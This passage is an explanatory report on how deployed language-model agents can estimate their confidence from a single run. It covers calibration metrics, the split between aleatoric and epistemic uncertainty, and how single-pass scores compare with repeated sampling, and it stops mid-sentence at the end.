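# Limits of single-pass confidence in deployed language-model agents

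## What single-pass confidence is and how it is judged

Single-pass confidence is an estimate of how likely a language model's work is to be right, made without having the model do the work again. It matters most for agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan, call software tools, read the results and take further steps, often with no person checking each step. Without an estimate like this, the software around the model treats a wrong account number the same as a right one.

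An agent's confidence estimate helps determine what it should do next. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) ask when to trust an agent and when it should defer to someone else, re-plan, ask a question or stop. The right fallback depends on the problem. For example, the agent should ask the user about an ambiguous instruction but look up a missing fact. Suppose an agent issues refunds, a refund to the wrong customer costs the shop 50 dollars, and a clarifying question costs it 5 dollars in lost goodwill. If asking always reveals the right order, the agent should issue the refund without asking whenever (1 − p) × 50 is less than 5, where p is the probability that it has already found the right order. This means p must be above 0.9. To apply such a rule, the agent needs a numerical confidence estimate that is a real probability.

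### One forward pass, many passes per answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far. It produces a raw score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. One pass yields only a probability for each possible next token. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes.

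"Single-pass" has a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, the score comes from one forward pass, for instance from the network's state at the last token of the question, before any answer exists. Surveys use the term more broadly. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls a method single-pass if it can produce a valid score from one generation or one forward pass alone, and includes methods that prompt the model to judge its own finished answer. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) sorts estimators by whether they need several full answers, one full answer, the opening of an answer, or only the prompt. A method that is single-pass in the broad sense can involve hundreds of forward passes, but the agent has to write the answer anyway, so the score adds little computation. This report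 uses the broad sense from here on because it is the useful one for agents.

### Where the score comes from

The most direct source is the set of probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Multiplying them gives the sequence probability:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the T tokens of the answer. The product shrinks as the answer grows. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12, even though each token has the same probability. The usual remedy is to take the T-th root, p(y | x)^(1/T), which is 0.9 in both cases. The calculation uses the token probabilities of the finished answer and produces one number between 0 and 1. The operator needs an interface that returns token probabilities, which some do not. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von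 der Wense, 2026) points out that this is the only confidence signal that exists by construction. Any other signal requires an extra prompt or some interpretation.

To compute P(True), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question, then gave it the question and answer in a new prompt that asked whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the "true" option. It needs the same access to token probabilities, plus one short extra call. P(True) was poorly calibrated and sat near 50% for typical answers when the prompt had no worked examples, but it became reasonably calibrated with twenty. Answers that scored above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

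Stated confidence is a cruder measure, obtained by prompting the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The model responds with a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure". The method uses only text, so it works with any model behind any interface. But the number is also generated text, and it changes with the wording of the request. Lin and colleagues report that the figures tend to be high and round.

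A probe estimates confidence from the network's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, rather than from its output. Developers train a small classifier on the activations from many answers marked right or wrong. In use, the classifier returns a probability of correctness with almost no extra computation. This requires marked examples and access to the model's internals, which rules out most closed models. Kadavath and colleagues built a related method that takes more training, called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, then trained the whole model, with an added output head, to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. P(IK) is strictly a single-pass score, though its training data came from heavy sampling. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) ranked questions it could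 answer above those it could not with an AUROC (explained below) of 0.864, but its calibration was often poor on kinds of task it had not trained on.

These sources can disagree about the same answer, and a model may do well on one and badly on another. Ou and colleagues compared methods on small Qwen and Llama models that answered without written reasoning. Among the single-pass scores, plain sequence probability had the best average rank, ahead of P(True) and stated confidence.

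### The alternative, and its price

Multi-sample confidence is a score based on how much several independent attempts at the same task agree. Its best-known forms are self-consistency, which is the share of sampled answers that match the chosen one, and semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

Operators have reason to want an alternative to repeated sampling. The computation it requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as Zhu and colleagues note, and the user waits longer. With an agent, one attempt may be a whole run, so ten attempts at a forty-step task take four hundred steps. Repetition also creates problems that don't arise with a quiz question. The same tool call can return something different a minute later because the environment has changed, and repeating an action such as a payment may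 carry it out twice. A single-pass score avoids these problems and can accompany every step.

### Judging a score on ten answers

A score is calibrated if, among the answers that receive confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so it doesn't identify which individual answers are correct. Checking it requires each answer's score and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. The table shows both for ten invented answers, six of them correct, under three different scores, with the results at the bottom.

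| Answer | Correct? | Graded score | Constant score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 3 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 4 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 5 | no | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 6 | yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 7 | yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 8 | no | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.94 |
| 9 | no | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.93 |
| 10 | no | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.91 |
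| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width. It is the average gap between each bin's mean confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Under the graded score, four of the five answers at 0.9 are right, as are two of the five at 0.3. Both gaps are 0.1, so ECE is 0.10. The choice of bins can change the result. With all ten answers in one bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.6 and ECE is zero, because overconfidence in the high-confidence answers cancels underconfidence in the low-confidence ones.

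The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For the graded score, it is (4 × 0.1² + 0.9² + 2 × 0.7² + 3 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. This equals a penalty for miscalibration (0.01), minus a credit for separating answers more likely to be right from those less likely to be (0.04), plus a term fixed by the overall success rate (0.24).

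AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. With the graded score, the right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 17/24, or 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5.

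The constant score assigns the base rate, 0.6, to every answer. Six in ten answers are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated and would have ranked first on ECE alone. But it is useless for choosing which answers to trust, since any cut-off accepts all of them or none. Its Brier score is the full 0.24 set by the base rate, because it does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

The inflated score, by contrast, ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its average confidence is 0.96 when the accuracy is only 0.6. With its threshold of 0.9, the refund agent would pay all ten refunds. The four wrong ones would cost 200 dollars, whereas asking a question in all ten cases would have cost 50. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude from cases of this kind that ranking is less useful for deployment than calibration. That seems right for an operator who must use the score as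 it is. But an operator with a log of past outcomes can raise the threshold to 0.955, which separates the right answers from the wrong ones in these ten cases. No threshold can do that for the constant score. Poor calibration is therefore easier to repair than poor ranking, as long as the new cases resemble the logged ones.

### Early promise, and what post-training did to it

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2, which were strong models at the time, on question answering and found that their probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read off the probability of each letter. The largest models were roughly calibrated across a wide range of subjects, and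 calibration improved with size.

The multiple-choice format partly explains the good calibration. Each answer is a single letter, so the probability is not split among "Washington", "George Washington" and other phrasings. Replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration. Agents rarely choose their next action from a lettered list, so the finding offers limited reassurance about them.

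It also concerned base models, which have only been trained to predict text. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, changes calibration. In a quick test by Kadavath and colleagues of models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the probabilities looked badly off, but dividing all the logits by 2.5 largely corrected them on three evaluations. This is the inflated score described in the table. Not every assistant was badly calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar level.

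Newer measurements are less favorable. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and assistant versions of six open-weight models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. From base to assistant, accuracy rose by about five percentage points on average, and ECE rose from about 0.06 to 0.22. In all six assistants, the percentages the models stated when asked outright were worse calibrated than P(True), with an ECE of at least 0.41. The test asked about every option, three out of four of them wrong, so a model that habitually states high confidence scores badly. Earlier work cited in the paper, by Tian and colleagues (2023), found stated confidence better calibrated than answer probabilities in assistant models, so which method is better calibrated probably depends on the model and the test.

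In the same experiments, models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own earlier reply than when the same answer came from the user. The difference averaged about 16 percentage points for P(True). Moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a score reduces the overconfidence without retraining.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, now a standard way to improve reasoning, also tends to make models overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training raised the average confidence of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and worsened its calibration on competition mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) can repair the damage. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), it gave a small Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning an ECE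 of 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, whereas further reinforcement learning left the AUROC at 0.809. The setting was favourable, however, because the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test.

Miscalibration can also arise without post-training. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), base models that are well calibrated on mathematics when they answer immediately become underconfident when they reason in writing first.

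Few calibration figures are public for the commercial models that many agents run on. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An operator who wants to use such a model's confidence therefore has to measure its calibration on the agent's own tasks.

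## Why one probability does not show where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose an agent has to answer whether a fair coin will land heads on its next toss and whether a certain minor treaty was signed before 1850. Its model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 both times. The coin's uncertainty is aleatoric, which means that it comes from real randomness or ambiguity in the question. The agent should accept 0.5 for the coin because, as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes of the same example, no extra context or training data would improve on it. The treaty's uncertainty is epistemic, which means that it comes from what the model does not know. More information can remove it, so the agent should check a reference work.

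A calibrated probability does not show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from missing knowledge, because calibration only constrains averages over all the questions given the same probability. Suppose a predictor gives 0.5 to heads for every fair coin, and 0.5 to a date before 1850 for every unfamiliar treaty. It is calibrated if half of those treaties date from before 1850. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that uses only coins. A calibrated predictor may output 0.5 because it has recognized a fair coin, or because it cannot tell a coin biased towards heads from one equally biased towards tails.

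### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability. For a yes/no question it is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 or 1. Splitting it into two parts takes more than one number. It takes a set of candidates for the true probability, each with a weight. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, write the split as

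H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + (H(p̄) − E[H(p)])

where p runs over the candidates, p̄ is their weighted average and E is the average over the weights. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the entropy that would remain on average if someone revealed the true probability. The second is the epistemic part. It equals the mutual information between the answer and the identity of the right candidate, or how many bits the second would reveal about the first.

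The coin has one candidate probability, 0.5, so all of its 1 bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. The treaty has two equally weighted candidates, 0 and 1. Each has zero entropy, so the full 1 bit is epistemic. Equally weighted candidates of 0.25 and 0.75 would give 0.81 bits of aleatoric and 0.19 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The average probability is 0.5 in all three cases.

In the usual Bayesian version, which Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, sets out, the candidates come from different settings θ of the model's parameters that are plausible given the training data D:

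H[p(y | x, D)] = E[H[p(y | x, θ)]] + I(y; θ | x, D)

An agent normally runs on one checkpoint, a single saved set of parameters. If its operator treats that checkpoint as the only possible model, θ is a constant and carries no information about the answer. The last term is then zero, and the formula classifies all the uncertainty as aleatoric, for both the treaty and the coin. The zero follows from the operator's assumption and does not measure the model's knowledge.

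### What a second answer adds

Johnson and colleagues ask for second-order calibration, which is stricter than ordinary calibration. For each group of questions it treats alike, a predictor must report both the average and the variance of the true probabilities. The correct variance is 0 for the coins and 1/4 for the treaties. But the data contain only answers, not true probabilities, so the variance cannot be fitted directly.

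Their solution is to train the model to predict pairs of independent answers to the same question. For the coin, a pair is two tosses. For the treaty, it is the answers of two historians, who agree because they both know the date. The table shows both examples.

| | Fair coin | Unknown treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pairs of answers | yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes, no-no: 1/4 each | yes-yes, no-no: 1/2 each |
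| Probability of a second "yes" after a first | 0.5 | 1 |
| Covariance: P(yes, yes) − P(yes)² | 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 |
| Aleatoric entropy | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Epistemic entropy | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The two answers are independent once the question is fixed, so any correlation that a calibrated model predicts between them must come from its failure to distinguish this question from others in the group. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on pairs has a second-order calibrated average and covariance, and that every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to one such model. They call using the first answer to predict the second "cheating", which does not help an expert.

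One answer per question is not enough to tell the coins from the treaties, because both produce a stream of answers that is half "yes". Copying each answer to make an artificial pair doesn't help either. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method from categories to numerical predictions, proves that a model trained on such copies recovers only the total uncertainty. With copied answers, the coin also yields only yes-yes and no-no, so its covariance rises to 1/4, the same as the treaty's.

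Only training requires the second answer. In use, the model writes one answer y to the question x, and the software computes the model's probability for y twice, first as usual and then with y shown as the other party's reply. Dividing the first probability by the second gives what Johnson and colleagues call cheat-corrected confidence. It is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the coin and 0.5/1 = 0.5 for the treaty. If the model is calibrated on pairs, one minus this score is an upper bound on the chance that the true process would never give the answer y. For the treaty the bound is 0.5, which equals the chance that a guess is wrong.

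Johnson and colleagues tested the idea on small images that more than 50 people had each labeled, taking the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. An ensemble of eight networks estimated an average epistemic variance of 0.014, but its actual squared error was 0.053. On a harder version with scrambled images, the error rose to 0.148 while the ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014. The better of two networks trained on paired answers estimated 0.054 against an error of 0.052 on the original images, and 0.153 against 0.150 on the scrambled ones. Disagreement among separately trained models is therefore not a safe substitute for paired answers, because the models can all miss the same pattern.

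They also trained a transformer with 19 million parameters to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a randomly chosen true statement, for instance that the digit is even. A statement can have low probability because the model is unsure of the digit or because many other true statements would also answer the request. Filtering by the corrected score kept more answers, with a lower rate of falsehood, than filtering by sequence probability. It also did better than sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning. But the score sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, usually on malformed answers. In a navigation task closer to an agent's work, a model using the same score avoided shortcuts across a frozen lake when it could not see where the ice was unsafe, even though its training demonstrations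 contained no accidents.

### More than two answers, and what they cost

Two independent answers per question determine only the average and variance of the true probabilities in a group of questions. Consider two groups, each with average 0.5 and variance 1/16. In the first, half the questions have a true probability of 0.25 and half 0.75. In the second, three quarters have a true probability of 0.5, and the rest are settled facts, half of them "yes". Looking things up would settle a quarter of the questions in the second group and none in the first. In both groups, two independent answers match 62.5% of the time, and sets of three answers also show no difference. The groups differ slightly with four answers per question, when all four agree in 32% of cases in the first group and 34% in the second.

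Ahdritz and colleagues therefore define higher-order calibration, which requires a predictor to report the full distribution of true probabilities in each group of questions that receive the same prediction. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average over each group. They approximate this standard with k independent answers to each question. One answer gives ordinary calibration, two give the scheme of Johnson and colleagues, and the remaining gap from higher-order calibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two answers are enough if the uncertainty is split using p(1 − p) instead of logarithmic entropy. That split gives the two groups above the same aleatoric figure, which is correct but does not identify the settled facts.

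The extra answers can come from several human experts, or from a large model whose behavior a smaller one is learning to copy, but some outcomes, such as a patient's recovery, happen only once. The amount of data the correction procedure needs also grows as the number of possible answers raised to the power k, which is manageable for yes/no questions but infeasible for free text.

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without some form of smoothing, collecting more pairs may not reduce the worst-case error of a check on whether a reported epistemic variance is right. Adding a little random noise to the predictor's reported average and variance solves this. The error then falls roughly as 1/√n for n pairs, so halving it takes about four times the data, and no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.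 The same calculation can also be used to correct both numbers after training. The guarantee covers yes/no outcomes and the noisy scores.

Treating the proportions in a small set of answers as probabilities can also mislead. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated worlds in which they could compute the exact probability of each outcome. When they had only a few answers per input, predictors that closely matched the distribution of observed proportions remained far from the distribution of true probabilities. For example, if a fair coin is tossed twice, the proportion of heads is 0 a quarter of the time, 1/2 half the time and 1 a quarter of the time, even though the probability of heads is always 1/2. The covariance in the table avoids this problem because it is zero for the coin.

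Hoarau calls a predictor epistemically calibrated if, among questions that receive the same reported distribution of probabilities, the share of "yes" answers equals that distribution's average. Hoarau proves that the spread of the distribution then adds nothing to a forecast of the answer. The coin and the treaty, for example, are both even bets regardless of spread, but the spread still matters when deciding whether to spend time on a lookup. Meeting Hoarau's criterion does not show that a predictor separates the two cases, since one that reported zero spread for both would also meet it.

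Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible given the input, but an agent can change its input. In the credit-risk world of Dai and colleagues, the best possible predictor errs on 2.6% of companies when the memo lists all eight financial factors and on 10.8% when it omits the cash buffer. No amount of training would remove the added errors, so they count as aleatoric, but a single query for the cash balance would remove most of them. Similarly, two careful readers may interpret an ambiguous customer request differently, but the agent can settle the meaning by asking the customer. An agent should accept aleatoric uncertainty only when, as with the coin, no available tool can add to the evidence.

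### The information may still be inside the network

These results limit what an output probability can guarantee, but they do not show that the network's internal activations lack information about the source of the uncertainty. The impossibility also depends on each question appearing only once, and ordinary text can answer the same question several times. Several documents may give the treaty's date, and they mostly agree, whereas records of coin tosses do not. A training corpus may therefore contain something like paired answers even though nobody collected them.

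Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested whether probes could distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They chose tokens on which a small model had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits, and ran the same text through a much larger model of the same family. If the larger model was nearly certain, they labeled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If it was about as unsure as the small one, they labeled it aleatoric. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

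With LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on new Wikipedia articles and somewhat less on other kinds of text. The best cut-off on the small model's own entropy scored 0.54, close to guessing. This gap is partly by design, because the narrow entropy range removes most of the usual correlation between the two models' uncertainty. The test also left out tokens on which the larger model was moderately sure, and including them lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 75%. Even so, the activations clearly held information that the output entropy did not.

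The same team tried a second test, which needs no larger model and resembles the cheating that Johnson and colleagues describe. They placed one of the small model's own candidate tokens in the prompt, as if it came from another document, and measured whether the model repeated it. Repetition should indicate missing knowledge. As expected, a small model trained on artificial questions copied supplied answers when the answer was fixed and ignored them when it was random. On real text, the method gave an AUROC of about 0.7 with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA but failed with the Pythia family, scoring 0.53 to 0.54.

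The probes are of limited use to an agent because the labels use a larger model as a proxy for the truth, so a fact that neither model knows counts as aleatoric. These facts include the address in a customer's account and this morning's stock level, which an agent ought to look up.

### This answer, or the model's attempts in general

A confidence score can also be ambiguous about what it predicts. Suppose a model solves an algebra problem in 70% of attempts, but its current attempt contains a sign error. The ideal confidence is 0 for this response and 0.7 for the model's ability to solve the problem. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "response calibration" for agreement with the first target and "capability calibration" for agreement with the second. An agent needs the response score to decide whether to send the answer, and the capability score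 to decide whether another attempt is worthwhile. P(True) estimates whether the response is correct, while P(IK) estimates the model's success rate from the question alone. A probability read at the end of one chain of reasoning depends on that chain, so it would estimate capability only if averaged over the other chains the model might have written.

Yang and colleagues prove that the capability Brier score equals the expected response Brier score minus a fixed amount, the variance of correctness across attempts. Suppose the model solves the algebra problem 70% of the time and its confidence estimate is 0.7. The expected response Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3, also 0.21, so the capability Brier score is zero, which is perfect. A test that grades one response per question would still give this estimate an average Brier score of 0.21, because of randomness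 in the model's sampling.

The difference matters when predicting how much retries will help. If the chance of success on one attempt is μ, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. Yang and colleagues made such predictions for Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems. Predictions based on perfect knowledge of whether one response was correct had a mean squared error of 0.054 for a single attempt and 0.154 for 64, because this method treats any problem the model fails once as one it will never solve. A linear probe trained to predict expected accuracy had errors of 0.047 and 0.013. Using probes or stated confidence to divide a fixed number of attempts among problems also worked better than dividing them equally.

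More attempts help only if the agent can identify the correct answer. A model that outputs "yes" to the treaty question half the time has an expected accuracy of 0.5, the same as for the coin. Ten attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer, but the agent would still need the reference work to identify it.

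## What repeated sampling adds, and what it misses

An agent with no reference work to consult can still run the model several times and check whether the answers match. Self-consistency and semantic entropy are the standard ways to measure that agreement.

Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 to improve accuracy, has four steps:

1. Run the model K times on the same prompt, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities so that the runs can differ.
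2. Keep the final answer of each run and discard the reasoning.
3. Take the most common answer, breaking ties at random.
4. Report the share of the K answers that match it.

If six of ten runs date the treaty to 1848, the answer is 1848 and the confidence is 0.6. Comparing answers character by character works for numbers and option letters. In free text, "1848" and "It dates from 1848" would count as different answers. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, compares meanings:

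1. Sample K answers.
2. For each pair, have a small language-inference model check whether each answer entails the other.
3. Put answers that entail each other into one group. "In the 1840s" follows from "1848" but does not imply it, so these go into separate groups.
4. Find the share p_c of the answers in each group c and compute the entropy, −Σ p_c log₂ p_c.

Suppose the ten answers are six versions of 1848, three of 1852 and one of 1839, all worded differently. Grouped by date, they have an entropy of 1.3 bits. Without grouping, the entropy would be log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, the same as for ten contradictory dates. As *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes, paraphrases of a correct answer raise token-level entropy without making the answer less reliable. Some versions of the method weight each answer by its sequence probability instead of counting answers equally.

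### What a single run leaves out

A model that reasons before it answers can reach the same answer by many paths. The probability that it gives answer a to question x is a sum over all the reasoning paths r that it might write:

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

One run follows one path, and the probability of its final answer token is only the last factor, P(a | x, r). Repeated runs sample each path r with probability P(r | x), so the share of runs that end in answer a estimates the whole sum over paths. The table gives an invented example with three paths. Each path makes its own answer almost certain and leaves a probability of 0.02 for answers other than A, B and C.

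| Path | Probability of the path | Answer | Probability of the answer at the end of the path | Overall share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.3 | B | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.2 | C | 0.98 | 0.20 |

A run that takes path 1 ends with a probability of 0.98 for A, although the model gives that answer in only 49% of runs. A run that takes path 2 ends with the same probability for B. Multiplying the answer's probability by the probabilities of the reasoning tokens does not give the 49%, because the product is the probability of one exact text. A path such as "factor the equation first" can be worded in a huge number of ways, each with a tiny probability.

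After a model reasons, a higher probability on its final answer can even mean that the answer is more likely to be wrong. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested each of two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with errors when it was on.

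Other single-pass scores can use more of the run than its last token. A stated confidence, a probe or an average over all the tokens can reflect doubts and abandoned attempts in the reasoning text. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a comparison presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that in mathematical reasoning, individual token probabilities were often close to their maximum and poorly calibrated, but patterns in the probabilities across the full reasoning text were more reliable. The study also tested two methods it calls multi-pass: prompting the model again to verify its answer, and Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the computation with random parts of the network switched off. Dropout improved calibration, but neither method measures agreement among sampled answers, so the comparison does not show how much repeated sampling helps.

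When a model answers in one token without writing any reasoning first, there are no intermediate paths to sum over. If a forward pass gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, a hundred samples can only estimate that 0.5, so sampling is useful only when the interface hides the probabilities. A short answer with several possible wordings is an intermediate case, because grouping samples that mean the same thing adds up the probability split among those wordings.

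The estimate also contains noise. If the true share of an answer is p, the standard error of its share in K independent samples is √(p(1 − p)/K). For p = 0.7 and ten samples this is about 0.14, so shares of 0.6 and 0.8 would both be common. Halving the error takes forty samples. The share also depends on the operator's sampling settings. Many systems sample at a temperature below 1, which shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1 and its only alternative has 0.3, the first answer appears in about 84% of samples at temperature 0.5.

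### Measurements on short questions

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how extra runs affect uncertainty estimates for three open models that write long reasoning (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). The 17 tasks had short answers and were mostly multiple choice. For each question, the researchers generated ten runs, each ending in an answer and a stated confidence, and repeatedly drew subsets of two, five or eight. They compared stated confidence, agreement between runs (self-consistency) and the average of the two. With several runs, the stated confidence is the mean over those that gave the majority answer. The table shows AUROC averaged over models and tasks.

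| Score | Runs | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both, averaged | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both, averaged | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

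A single stated confidence did better than agreement between two runs on 15 of the 17 tasks, and better than agreement among five runs on nine of them. Agreement among eight runs did better on all three averages, but a single stated confidence beat it on computer science, business and the larger mathematics set. An operator who can make only three or four runs therefore has little reason to prefer agreement alone to a stated confidence.

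With two runs, agreement beat a single stated confidence only in law and on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. On AIME, the average AUROC across models was 0.664 for one stated confidence and 0.826 for agreement between two runs. But AIME had only 60 problems, and the models differed widely. Stated confidence was close to guessing for two of them and reached 0.853 for the third. Asking for a confidence in a simpler way also improved the stated-confidence result on AIME considerably. In law, stated confidence scored only 0.574, so agreement could beat it even with a low score.

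Combining agreement and stated confidence over two runs did better than using either signal alone over eight runs on 14 tasks. Agreement over eight runs was slightly better on AIME and law, and stated confidence over eight runs was slightly better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties, since agreement between two runs can only be 0.5 or 1, which leaves most questions tied until stated confidence is added. Del and colleagues found that the two signals were least correlated with few runs, and that their exact weighting hardly mattered. An operator with a threshold like the refund agent's would still have to calibrate the combined score.

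The same combination does much less to improve the choice of answer. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, across eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 comparisons showed an improvement over a plain majority vote after correction for multiple tests. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. A confidence score can therefore help decide which questions to pass to a person even if it almost never changes the winning answer.

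With smaller models and shorter answers, extra samples may add little even to the ranking. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on four question-answering sets. Sequence probability had an AUROC of about 0.84 on three of them and 0.67 on the yes/no questions of BoolQ. On the two sets where the similarity of five separate samples was measured on its own, its AUROC was 0.76 and 0.79, below that of sequence probability both times.

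The hybrid method of Hobelsberger and colleagues multiplies an answer's negative log-probability by its average dissimilarity to ten further samples. Compared with sequence probability, it raised AUROC by at most 0.014, and on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K it lowered AUROC from 0.838 to 0.786. Hobelsberger and colleagues judge the hybrid the most reliable method overall. Their results support this better for calibration than for ranking, since the hybrid had the lower ECE on three of the four datasets. However, the methods did not all score the same answers, and accuracy on the trivia questions was 0.61 for the answers scored by sequence probability and 0.51 for those scored by sample similarity. ECE also depended on a rescaling fitted to the test data.

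Stated confidence did badly in the same test. On GSM8K it averaged 98.8%, but the model got 65% of the problems right, and the AUROC was 0.548. The reasoning models in the study by Del and colleagues did better on the same set, with an AUROC of 0.687 from one run. Stated confidence may therefore work less well for small models that answer briefly than it did in that study.

### Stated confidences that contradict each other

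Another way to test a model's confidence in an answer is to compare it with the model's confidence in rival answers. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example of a model that has no information about a person named Kang Ji-hwan. It might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Each figure might look reasonable alone, but they can't both be right, because the claims are mutually exclusive and the figures add up to 120%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the excess to suggestibility, meaning that when a model has little information about a claim, seeing it in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it.

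Their method has the model generate alternative answers, called distractors, and then rate each claim in a separate prompt. Separate prompts are essential. If the model sees all the candidates together, it can make the numbers add up by simple arithmetic, which hides the contradiction. The method then divides the original confidence c₀ by the total:

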